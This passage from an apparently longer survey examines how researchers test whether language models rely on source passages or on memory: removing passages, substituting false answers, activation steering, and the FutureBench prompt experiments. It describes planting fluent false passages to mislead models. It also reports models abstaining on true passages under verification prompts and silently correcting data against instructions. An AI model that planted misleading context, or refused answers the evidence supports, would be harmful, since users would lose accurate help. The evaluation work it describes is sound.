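| Postwar boom, with excerpt | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 1.2 |
| Merrow letter removed | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits | 4 |
| Merrow letter supplied | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 1.2 |

In the first row, the option with probability 0.85 contributes about 0.20 bits to *H* and the other three contribute about 0.22 bits each, for a total of about 0.85 bits. The excerpt reduces *H* to 0.24 bits, a gain of about 0.6 bits. The Merrow letter gives a gain of about 1.76 bits. A model with the source text would be equally confident on both questions, but the text would have reduced its uncertainty much more on the second.

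To check that the measures worked on people, Liusie and colleagues asked three graduate students to answer RACE++ questions without the passages. The students averaged 92% on the 100 questions where the passage-free model was most certain and 32%, not far above chance, on the 100 where it was least certain. They also answered the 50 questions with the highest information gain and the 50 with the lowest, first without the passage and then with it. The passage improved their accuracy by about 70 percentage points on the high-gain questions and by less than 25 on the low-gain ones.

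This is good evidence that exam writers could use a model to find questions that people can answer without reading the passage. But the trial was small, and graduate students know more than most people who take school English exams. Liusie and colleagues point out that a question can pass this check and still be bad for other reasons.

Neither measure depends on whether the model's most probable answer is correct. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.85 to option D, the one about the wheat harvest, without the Merrow letter, and 0.97 to C with it. The information gain would be 0.6 bits, the same as for the postwar boom, even though the letter had changed the answer. Testers should therefore compare the answers as well as the entropies.

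The gain can be negative. If a passage contradicts the answer a model favors without it, and the model then splits its probability equally between two options, *H* rises to 1 bit. Liusie and colleagues found a few questions with negative gains, and their passage-free model did badly on them. They attribute this to passages that conflicted with ordinary knowledge of the world.

### The history questions in MMLU

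MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and AI developers have quoted scores on it for years. Three of the subjects are high school US history, European history and world history. Most of their questions begin with a source excerpt, much like the AP questions, but some depend on the excerpt more than others.

One European history question includes a passage from Émile Zola's novel *Germinal* and asks which movement typically shared its direct concern for the welfare of the working classes. The options are capitalist, scientific, communist and existentialist. The question itself describes the relevant part of the passage, so a reader can choose "communist" without reading the passage.

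Another question gives part of the Act of Supremacy of 1534 and asks what Parliament wanted to argue the act would do. Someone who vaguely remembers that the act made Henry VIII head of the Church of England might choose the option that it gave the king a new position of authority. But the excerpt describes him as already the rightful head and promises to end abuses, so the correct option is that the act would end corruption in the Church. This question is much better at detecting reliance on a general memory of the period, although a model that has memorised the act could still answer it without the excerpt.

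Ordinary MMLU scores do not show whether a model used the excerpt or prior knowledge, because the model always receives the excerpt. Mai and Liang publish scores for each subject, along with every prompt and answer, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. A tester could delete the excerpts from the history prompts and run the prompts again. Everything else would have to stay the same, since Mai and Liang's scores with standardised prompts differed from the developers' own by as much as 5 points.

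Contamination makes even a careful comparison harder to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for it in three ways, using six models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. First they searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and a good part of the question's wording, and 13.8% met both conditions. The search used only the first 150 characters of each question. For many history questions this would be mostly the start of the excerpt, so the search may have found the historical document and missed the question about it.

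Next they tested what the models remembered. In one test, they hid one wrong option, told the model the correct answer and asked it to write the missing text. In another, they hid a word from the question. On average, the models succeeded on at least one of these tests for 72.5% of the questions.

That figure probably overstates memorisation. A good reader can often fill in a missing word from the rest of a sentence without having seen it before, and the hidden-word test alone had a success rate of 47.4%. Reproducing a wrong option word for word, which happened 14.2% of the time, is harder to explain without memorisation. Some wrong options are predictable, but many are not, so at least part of MMLU was very likely in the models' training data.

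The third experiment included high school US history. GPT-4o rewrote the questions to describe people, events and other key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points in law and ethics but by only 2.1 in history, from 82.3% to 80.2%. The drop in history amounts to two answers, because six models each answered about 16 history questions.

The models evidently did not depend much on the exact wording of those few history questions, but they could still have answered from prior knowledge. A model with prior knowledge of who opposed American imperialism will also identify Bryan from a description of his presidential campaigns, and it will not need his speech for either question. Removing the passage tests whether a model needs it, which rewording the question does not.

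### Interpreting the scores

A model that answers a question correctly without the passage does not need it, but may still use the passage when it has one. A historian who already knows Bryan's views may still read his speech closely and would change her answer if it contained something unexpected. Similarly, GPT-4 may have used the SAT passages even for questions it could answer without them, and its two scores don't rule this out.

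A model can also score high without the passage and without knowing any history. Reich's students picked up clues from the wording of exam questions, and a model can do the same. Testers can reveal these clues by withholding the passage for questions about invented sources, such as the Merrow letter, because the model has nothing to recall. For questions about real events, they can show the options without the question, or ask the question without the options. Names can also be clues. The MHER benchmark, which covers people in Mongol-era sources, has models judge names without the evidence.

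Similar scores with and without the passage can mean either that the questions do not need the passage or that the model cannot understand it. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, tested an ELECTRA model on Cambridge English exams at four levels. Without the passages, it scored about 50% at every level. With them, it scored 90.4% at the lowest level but only 56.9% at the second highest, where the passages added less than 6 points. The advanced questions were no easier to guess, so the gain was small because the model was worse at reading the advanced passages.

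Besides finding bad items, testers can ask questions without the passage to sort the facts a model knows from those it does not, as the FutureBench benchmark does. They can also check that a new set of questions works as intended. *OKBench* (2025) describes a system that automatically writes multiple-choice questions from recent news articles. Human annotators who tried a sample got 10% right before reading the articles and 100% afterwards. That gap is close to ideal for source-grounded questions, but models may later be able to answer them without the articles if developers include those articles in training data.

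## Changing the answer in the passage: the entity substitution test

A model may already know the answer that a passage gives, so a tester can check whether it uses the passage by changing the answer there and asking the question again. Longpre and colleagues automated this test in 2021, and later researchers have mostly copied their method or tried to fix it.

One of their examples is the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", with a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When they replaced Germany with Taiwan in the passage and asked again, the model still answered Germany.

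### How the substitution works

Software first filters a set of questions, keeping only those whose answer is a named person, place or organisation, a date or a number. This probably excludes nearly every question about why something happened. The software also matches each answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database that lists other names for the same thing.

The software then picks a substitute and replaces the original answer with it throughout the passage. The tester gives the model the edited passage with the unchanged question and records whether the model answers with the original answer, the substitute or something else. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, so a wrong answer after the edit probably doesn't mean the question was too hard.

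They used four rules for choosing the substitute. The examples in the table replace Saint Peter in a passage about who guards the gates of heaven.

| Rule | Where the substitute comes from | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus substitution | Answers of the same type in the same set of questions | Mary Quant | Whether the model follows an ordinary false answer |
| Popularity substitution | Wikidata entries of the same type, chosen by how many people view their Wikipedia pages | John Wayne | Whether fame makes a false answer easier to accept |
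| Type swap | Answers of a different type | The United Nations | How the model handles nonsense |
| Alias substitution | Other names for the original answer | Simon Peter | Whether a harmless edit also disturbs the model |

Human graders checked a sample of the edited passages. They judged that the substitute fitted the sentence in 84% of the corpus substitutions, compared with 98% for the original answers. They identified the expected answer in 82% of the corpus substitutions and 91% of the originals, so some of the items were faulty or confusing even for people.

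### The memorisation ratio

The main score is the memorisation ratio. If *o* is the share of replies that give the original answer and *s* the share that give the substitute, the ratio is

*M* = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

Suppose a tester asks a model which country the United States declared war on in April 1917, using 100 versions of the passage that each replace Germany with a different country. The model answers "Germany" 30 times, the substitute country 50 times and something else 20 times. *M* is 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%.

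A second model answers "Germany" 3 times, the substitute country 5 times and something else 92 times. Its ratio is also 37.5%, although it almost always fails the task. The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute, so a tester should publish all three shares.

Such answers were common in 2021. "El Pollo Loco" means "the crazy chicken", but when one passage was edited to say it means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Other answers, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros, only looked wrong because the marking was strict.

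A model's design can also cause a low ratio. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that could answer only by copying a phrase from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero because the edit had removed the original answer, but it still picked a wrong phrase at least 15% of the time.

### What the models of 2021 did

Most of the experiments used T5, a Google model that the researchers trained further on questions paired with passages. They tested sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, both on questions from that training and on new questions whose answers had appeared in it.

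These models were small by current standards and had been trained for one task, so the results do not show that a bigger model today is more likely to ignore its source. Much of what the models recalled also came from the extra training. One T5 model had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions but 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

The extra training had also taught the models to sometimes ignore the passage. A search program supplied the training passages, and some did not contain the answer, so a model could do better by ignoring those. The ratio was higher when the search program was worse. When the researchers added edited passages to the training set, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unedited news articles, which the model had not trained on, rose by 4.4 percentage points.

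When the answer was a person, the models also followed the passage more often if the substitute was well known, but only on questions similar to those in the training set. A tester who replaces Wellington with Napoleon might therefore get a different score from one who replaces him with an obscure colonel. Augenstein reports that, in later work, how often a fact changes was a better predictor than popularity of whether a passage would sway a model.

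Nonsensical substitutes made the models fall back on the original answer, especially when it was a number or a date. When a name replaced a number, the models gave the original number at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This is arguably sensible, but it raises their memorisation ratio.

### More convincing false passages

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the models were reacting to clumsy editing. In one of their examples, changing only the city's name produced a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. The rest of the sentence still pointed to the original answer, and when asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

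They therefore had ChatGPT invent a new passage to support each false answer. To choose the false answers, they asked a model each question without a passage, recorded its answer and the background it gave, and picked a false answer of the same type. They used a separate program to check that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped questions on which the model did not repeat its original answer when shown its own background as evidence.

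The models mostly followed the new passages. On questions about facts from Wikidata, GPT-4 had a memorisation ratio of 8.9% when it received two false passages and nothing else, and ChatGPT's was 3.7%. With simple substitutions, both had tended to give their remembered answers, and larger models had done so more than smaller ones from the same family. Xie's group thought the larger models might be better at detecting sentences that did not make sense.

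*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* draws the same lesson from the two studies. It compares a 47% rate of keeping the remembered answer in the 2021 experiments with a 96% rate of following the text in Xie's, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The studies also used different models, so the comparison cannot show how much the writing alone contributed.

When the prompt contained one passage supporting the remembered answer and one against it, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4%, and to about 80% on the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. This bias matters for history questions that come with several documents, because a model may answer from whichever document matches its prior knowledge.

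Their passages read smoothly but sometimes contained anachronisms. One names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's official website as proof, though France has not been a kingdom since 1848. The checking program tested whether a passage supported its answer, as this one does, but not whether it fit the period.

### How far the false answer is from the truth

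In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error. For 1,294 questions, including 200 whose answer was a year, they made several versions of each document with answers ranging from nearly right to absurd. One question asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct year is 1976.

| Year in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 1975 |
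| 1976 | 1976 |
| 1965 | 1965 |
| 1987 | 1977 |
| 1899 | 1975 |
| 2053 | 1975 |

GPT-4o accepted an error of 11 years in one direction but not in the other. In the second case, it gave a year that was neither its first answer nor the one in the document. It rejected both extreme years. Thompson was born in 1918, so a reader who knew roughly when he lived could reject 1899 without knowing the right answer.

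The same pattern appeared across the benchmark. Models adopted the false answer less often the further it was from the truth, and less often when they had given their own answer a high probability beforehand. A score on edited passages therefore depends partly on which errors the tester chose, such as whether a battle was moved by ten years or four hundred.

Wu and colleagues also reversed the 2021 scoring, counting it as a mistake to follow a false document, because they wanted models to reject bad documents. GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time and had the best overall accuracy, but GPT-4o would have scored higher than Claude Opus under the 2021 rules.

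*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) again rewards models for following the text. One part of the benchmark pairs about 1,000 school science questions with several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no passage. With the false passages, it gave the passage's wrong answer only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. Larger models did not reliably follow the passages more often than smaller ones.

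The subject matter is a more likely explanation for GPT-4o's resistance than clumsy editing, because these passages were fluent. Xie's group examined 50 cases in which models had resisted their passages and found that most involved common sense that was hard to override or passages that didn't clearly contradict the remembered answer. A claim that wood is magnetic contradicts much of what a model has learned about the world, while a false date for a committee appointment contradicts one fact. Most history questions are closer to the committee example, but a passage that put an aeroplane at Waterloo would contradict much more.

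More recent models can rely too much on the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt also contained a plausible false passage.

### Czech and Slovak facts

Most of these experiments used facts from English-language sources that may have appeared many times in the models' training data. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, instead used local facts from Czechia and Slovakia. They turned questions by native speakers into short data entries, each stating a relation between two things, such as a battle and its date. To make false entries, they randomly swapped names, dates and places for others of the same type, much as in corpus substitution. A third set of entries used invented names.

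Nine openly available models then turned the entries into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. They produced more than 100,000 outputs, too many to mark by hand, so another language model rated how faithful each one was from 1 to 5.

With Kimi K3 as the judge, the false entries scored 0.049 points lower than the true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was 0.177 points on the same outputs. Both gaps are small, but a researcher who used only DeepSeek would have reported an effect more than three times as large as a researcher who used only Kimi.

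The researchers trusted Kimi more than DeepSeek because it agreed better with human markers. On 108 outputs held back for checking, Kimi's agreement was 0.711, where 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek's was 0.350. But Kimi was biased too, scoring true entries 0.35 points higher than the human markers did and false entries 0.16 points higher. The 0.19 difference between these biases is nearly four times the gap Kimi was used to measure, and correcting for it would eliminate the gap. The human-marked sample contained unusually many difficult cases, so the correction may not apply to the full set. Still, Kochelka and colleagues rightly say they cannot cleanly separate such a small effect from the judge's bias.

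The models' ignorance of the facts cannot fully explain why the effect was small. When the researchers asked them to sort entries into true, false and fictional, the smallest models did barely better than chance, and the large ones got just over half right. But their sentences were almost equally faithful whether they had classed an entry as true or as false, with average scores of 4.94 and 4.92.

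The task probably helped as well, because models are less likely to correct data when turning it into a sentence than when answering a question. The result is good evidence that large models can copy a false fact, but weaker evidence of how they would answer a history question.

### Misreading or spotting an error

A model that answers "Germany" when the passage has "Taiwan" may have rejected the passage for a good reason. A historian who found that sentence in a typescript would suspect a copying error, because Taiwan was a Japanese colony in 1917 and Japan was on the same side as the United States.

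Some models seem to detect errors. In the Czech and Slovak study, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because the date was before his birth. In another case, the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, but the model wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to keep all values exactly. The first reply shows that the model had processed the false date. The second reply could be a silent correction or a failure to use the data, and its wording does not show which.

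In one *ClashEval* example, GPT-4o said without a document that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. When given a document that named his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which is correct. It had not given that answer from memory, so it almost certainly used the document, either by working out what the joke name stood for or by finding a clue elsewhere in the text. *ClashEval* still counts this answer as not following the document.

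One reply to this objection is that the question should make clear which answer is wanted, as with the Baltimore report on the *Titanic*. If the question begins "According to the passage", the only correct answer is Taiwan, however implausible the passage is. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, go further and argue that a relevant passage should always take priority over a model's own knowledge, because the world keeps changing. That makes sense for a question about the current president but is less convincing for one about 1917, so a history question needs the explicit wording.

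The wording of the prompt determines how to mark the answer, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow the instructions or explain why it didn't. Ming and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the information in the passage, yet when the passage was false, it failed to give the passage's answer about half the time. A model that fails such an item has been unfaithful to the source, but it may have fully understood it.

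The tester could follow up by asking whether the passage contains a mistake and, if so, where. A model that points to the word "Taiwan" must have used the passage, because nothing else in the prompt mentions it. It is better to ask this separately, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 90% to 85% when the FaithEval prompt included an instruction to reply "conflict" if documents disagreed.

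The explicit wording also cannot fix a bad edit. If the software replaces "Germany" but leaves "German submarines" and "Berlin", the passage supports two answers. Shaier and colleagues mention another study that found substitution could damage a passage's grammar, which may lower scores for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge.

A careful writer would choose a smaller change and revise the rest of the passage to match. The original passage places the American declaration of war in April 1917, more than two years after the war began. If the planted date is April 1916, "more than two years" has to become "more than a year". A longer passage might also mention President Wilson's re-election in November 1916 as an earlier event, and the writer would have to move or cut that reference.

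Having a model rewrite the whole passage is quicker, but *MemoReason* (2026) points out that this can change the sentence structure and where the evidence appears. A lower score might then mean only that the new passage is harder to read. The benchmark avoids this problem by filling the same templates with real or fictional details.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also investigate a remembered answer by changing the model's internal state instead of the passage. Lou, Hu and colleagues did this in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), using four openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that shifts the model between using its prior knowledge and using the passage.

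They gave a model pairs of prompts. One asked for the capital of France, and the other asked the same question after stating that the capital is Lyon. They used only questions that the model answered correctly alone but answered with the planted answer when it had the passage. Then they averaged the activations at the end of each kind of prompt and found the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, *v*:

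*v* = average without the passage − average with the passage

To steer the model on a new question, they added a multiple of *v* to its activations *h* at that layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards its prior knowledge and a negative *α* towards the passage. The experiment used NQ-Swap, a set of questions made with the 2021 substitution method.

| Model | Remembered answer, before and after steering to memory | Passage's answer, before and after steering to the passage |
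|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Steering can show something that scores cannot, which is that a model processed the passage even though it answered from memory. If a model first answers "Germany" and then answers "Taiwan" to the same prompt after steering, it must have processed the word "Taiwan" the first time too, because the word could only have come from the passage. But steering Llama towards the passage added only about 6 percentage points, so for most of its remembered answers, we still can't tell whether it failed to process the passage or processed it and answered from memory anyway.

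It is also unclear what the direction represents, because one prompt in each pair had a passage and the other had none. The direction may partly reflect the presence of any passage. Lou and colleagues tested this by building directions from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant. On one dataset, steering with the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, while the direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%, so much of the effect does not depend on a conflict between two answers.

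The direction, which the researchers derived from NQ-Swap, worked unevenly on other data. It raised Llama's share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set of questions, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. Steering also made the models less accurate on questions with no conflicting passage. Fouilhé and colleagues describe a similar problem with attention heads, the components that move information between words. Researchers had labelled some heads as favouring the passage and others as favouring memory, but a slight change in the degree of conflict could make them switch roles.

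## Passages with true, false and missing answers: FutureBench

Steering a model from the inside requires access to its parameters, but anyone can change the instruction that comes with a passage. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested how much that instruction matters by giving six models the same questions and passages about news events, with different rules for using the passages. Asking the models to check whether a passage was trustworthy made some of them much more likely to repeat a false claim.

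FutureBench has 3,629 questions, all about events with known dates. It does not test prediction, unlike an unrelated Together AI benchmark of the same name.

### Building the questions and passages

The questions come from an earlier benchmark, *TiEBe*. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) started from Wikipedia pages that list the notable events of a year, either worldwide or in one of 22 countries. They downloaded the news articles those pages cited and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write questions and answers from them. One question asks whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, and the answer is Xavier Becerra.

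Lai and Huang used 1,827 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, and 1,802 about events between November 2024 and April 2026. They tested five models on the earlier events, which happened before those models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. They tested the same five models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the later events, which happened after all six models' cutoffs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unavailable when they ran the earlier questions.

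An event's date does not show whether a particular model can answer questions about it from prior knowledge, so every model first answered the questions without passages. Questions that a model answered correctly are known items for that model, and those it got wrong or declined to answer are unknown items. Of the 1,825 earlier questions with complete results, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. On the later events, the models got between 1.3% and 10.0% right, and some of those answers needed no recent knowledge. For example, one question from an April 2026 entry asks what office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022.

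Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote three news-style passages of similar length for each question. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false passage supports a planted answer, and the insufficient passage leaves the question open. For the question about Biden's nominee, the planted answer is Julian Castro. Gemini wrote 96.8% of the false passages directly as fluent accounts, and entity substitution produced only 0.9%, so the models had few clumsy edits to notice.

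Software then searched each passage for the answers. A true passage had to contain the correct answer, a false one had to contain the planted answer but not the correct one, and an insufficient one had to contain neither. The researchers regenerated any passage that failed. This check catches obvious mistakes, but a passage can pass it by mentioning Becerra without making clear that Biden nominated him. Lai and Huang prepared a sample of 100 items for review but don't report any human judgments of them.

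Each reply gets one of four labels. The examples are possible replies to the question about Biden's nominee.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stick | The reply matches the correct answer | Xavier Becerra |
| Follow | The reply matches the planted answer | Julian Castro |
| Reject | The model abstains | Not supported |
| Wrong | The reply gives any other answer | Another politician |

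The main score is the adoption rate, which is the share of replies labeled Follow when the passage is false. Like ClashEval and unlike FaithEval, FutureBench always counts the factual answer as correct. It does so even when the instruction gives the passage priority, so a model can lose marks for following its instructions.

### Checking a passage and trusting it

The prompts differ in whether the model has to check the passage and in whether it should follow the passage or its prior knowledge when the two conflict.

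| Prompt | Does the model check the passage? | Which source wins a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Its own knowledge |
| Passage-first | No | The passage |
| Verify | Yes | The passage, unless the model distrusts it and abstains |
| Soft | It weighs the passage against its own knowledge | Its own knowledge |
| Adversarial-Aware | No, but it gets a warning that the passage may be deliberately misleading | Its own knowledge |
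| Knowledge-Anchor | It answers first, then compares its answer with the passage | Its own knowledge |

Most of the results compare Baseline with Verify. Under Baseline, a model whose prior knowledge conflicts with the passage should answer from that knowledge. Under Verify, the model must check that the passage is relevant, consistent and sufficient, then use the passage as "the primary basis for your decision". It may use prior knowledge to detect obvious contradictions, but if it finds the passage unreliable, it must abstain, even if it could answer correctly from prior knowledge.

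On the earlier events, Verify made all five models worse with both kinds of passage.

| Model | Planted answer adopted, Baseline → Verify | Correct with true passage, Baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |

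Verify made o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, adopt the planted answer on 976 questions where it had not done so under Baseline, and stop adopting it on only 6. The difference, 970 of the 1,825 questions with complete results, is the increase of 53.2 percentage points. Under Baseline, o4-mini had answered 707 of the 976 questions correctly. For GPT-5.1, the equivalent figure was 552 of 599.

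The passage-free test shows whether the models were giving up answers they could supply on their own.

| Model | Known items: Baseline adoption, change under Verify | Unknown items: Baseline adoption, change under Verify |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2%, +16.4 points | 91.6%, +0.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0%, +12.3 points | 92.8%, −0.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1%, +14.9 points | 94.0%, +1.5 points |
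| GPT-5.1 | 33.1%, +37.3 points | 76.4%, +13.9 points |
| o4-mini | 21.9%, +60.4 points | 53.8%, +41.1 points |

Every model's adoption rate rose more on known items than on unknown ones, partly because three of the models already adopted more than 90% of the planted answers on unknown items, which left little room for an increase. The rise on known items is still important because the models had answered those items correctly without a passage, so lacking an answer of their own does not explain why they adopted the planted ones.

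### One question, two opposite mistakes

In April 2021, Republican Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form the America First Caucus. One FutureBench question asks for the group's name, and the false passage gives it as the Freedom First Caucus.

Under Baseline, o4-mini gave the correct name with either passage. Under Verify, it repeated the false passage's answer, "Freedom First Caucus", but abstained when it had the true passage. o4-mini did the same on 195 of the 877 questions it had answered correctly under Baseline with each passage, and GPT-5.1 did so on 186 of 958.

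FutureBench passages come without an author, publisher or publication date, so the model could not start with sourcing, as Wineburg's historians did. A fluent false report can be relevant, consistent and apparently sufficient. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found a similar problem in three small models, which were told to abstain if a passage did not contain enough information. They did so reliably when the answer was missing, but answered 41.6% of questions that came with a misleading passage. Setiawan points out that this instruction makes a model judge whether the passage is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

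The abstentions on true passages are harder to explain. Of the 550 correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost, 536 became abstentions. Lai and Huang treat this as a model withholding an answer that the evidence supports, but their figures suggest that some of the true passages may not have supported the answer very well.

DeepSeek-V3 got 77.4% of the earlier questions right under Baseline with a true passage, or about 1,413 questions. For this model, 749 of the earlier questions were known items. If it got all of those right, it got about 62% of its unknown items right. If it missed a tenth of the known items, it got about 69% of the unknown ones right. Yet when it had a false passage for an unknown item, it gave the passage's answer 91.6% of the time. There is no obvious reason for false passages to be more effective than true ones on unknown items, so probably either the true passages stated their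 answers less clearly or the marking of correct answers was stricter.

If the passages were at fault, some of GPT-5.1's abstentions were reasonable, because it could fill a gap in a passage from memory under Baseline but not under Verify. Asking the models to answer from the true passages alone would help show whether the passages were at fault. Lai and Huang publish results for that instruction only with false passages.

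They also prompted o4-mini to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. They used 31 questions about later events for which it had known the answer and kept it under Baseline, but had adopted the planted answer under Verify. It still adopted the planted answer 27 times, and its explanations did not mention its earlier answer or any conflict.

### Events after the training cutoff

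On the later events, the Verify prompt raised adoption only for o4-mini, from 80.5% to 94.2%. Adoption hardly changed for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which adopted more than 90% of the planted answers under either prompt. It fell by 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, 10.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.0 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Those three models did not get better at telling true passages from false ones. Verify mostly made Claude answer less often. Claude stopped adopting the planted answer on 247 questions, but it abstained on 243 of them and answered only 4 correctly. It also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly from true passages under Baseline, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

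A model given a false passage about an unfamiliar event has no knowledge to correct it, so abstaining is arguably the best it can do. For the same reason, a high adoption rate on these questions is not very alarming. A person who had missed the news would also believe a plausible report. As with an invented document, the result mainly shows that the model used the text.

Verify combines a check with a rule that favours the passage. To separate them, Lai and Huang ran more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. The table gives the share of planted answers that each model adopted.

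| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
| Passage-first | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Verify | 92.2% | 79.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Soft | 94.6% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 69.0% |

Giving the passage priority without a check (Passage-first) raised adoption in all five models. Adding the check (Verify) then lowered it in all five. For Llama, the drop was larger than the rise, so adoption was lower under Verify than at Baseline. For o4-mini, adoption rose 15.1 points and then fell only 1.8. The priority rule therefore probably caused the harm, and the check probably reduced it somewhat.

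This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the check. Verify also requires the model to abstain if the passage is inadequate, whereas Passage-first lets it answer from its own knowledge. Two shorter or differently worded checking prompts, which let o4-mini fall back on its own knowledge, still produced adoption rates of 89.5% and 93.0%, well above Baseline. Both told the model to rely on a passage that passed the check, so in practice they gave priority to a convincing false passage. Lai and Huang also ran the comparison only on later events, where the models had few correct answers to lose, so the comparison cannot fully explain the results on earlier events.

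### Warning the model

The Adversarial-Aware prompt warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge when the two conflict. Lai and Huang tested each model with this prompt on the earlier questions that it had answered correctly under Baseline but with the planted wrong answer under Verify. GPT-5.1 returned to the correct answer on 546 of 552 questions, and o4-mini on 611 of 707. The other three models did so on 82.5% to 94.7% of their questions.

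These figures are less impressive than they look, because the models had already answered all those questions correctly under Baseline, which also favours their own knowledge. Comparing the warning directly with Baseline is more informative. On known items, the warning cut DeepSeek-V3's adoption rate from 63.2% to 29.8% and GPT-5.1's from 33.1% to 12.9%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model.

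The warning helped less when o4-mini had little relevant knowledge. On the 902 recent questions, it lowered adoption from 82.3% under Baseline to 75.2%, but it also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. Knowledge-Anchor, in which the model answers from its own knowledge before looking at the passage, did not reduce adoption.

A warning like this would be a mistake if the question were about what the source contains, as with the Baltimore newspaper's false report on the *Titanic*.

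### How much of the score is the instruction?

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen systems with two different instructions and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The strict instruction tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one lets the model prefer its own knowledge if the documents contradict well-known facts. Each model's score covers only questions it had answered correctly without documents.

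Models gave the planted answer more often under the strict instruction, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on three sets of questions. On one set of trivia questions, the rate rose from about 8% to 20% for GPT-5.6 and from about 6% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, a Llama model given the same altered passage under both instructions correctly answered *Tomb Raider* under the soft one but gave the planted answer, *Uncharted*, under the strict one.

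Zhou and colleagues also had people check 1,000 of the altered passages, and 88.1% met every standard, including fluency and support for the planted answer. The effect of the instruction was slightly larger when the researchers counted only those passages, so faulty passages are unlikely to have produced it. The adoption rates are much lower than in FutureBench, perhaps partly because each prompt can contain several passages and only one has a planted answer.

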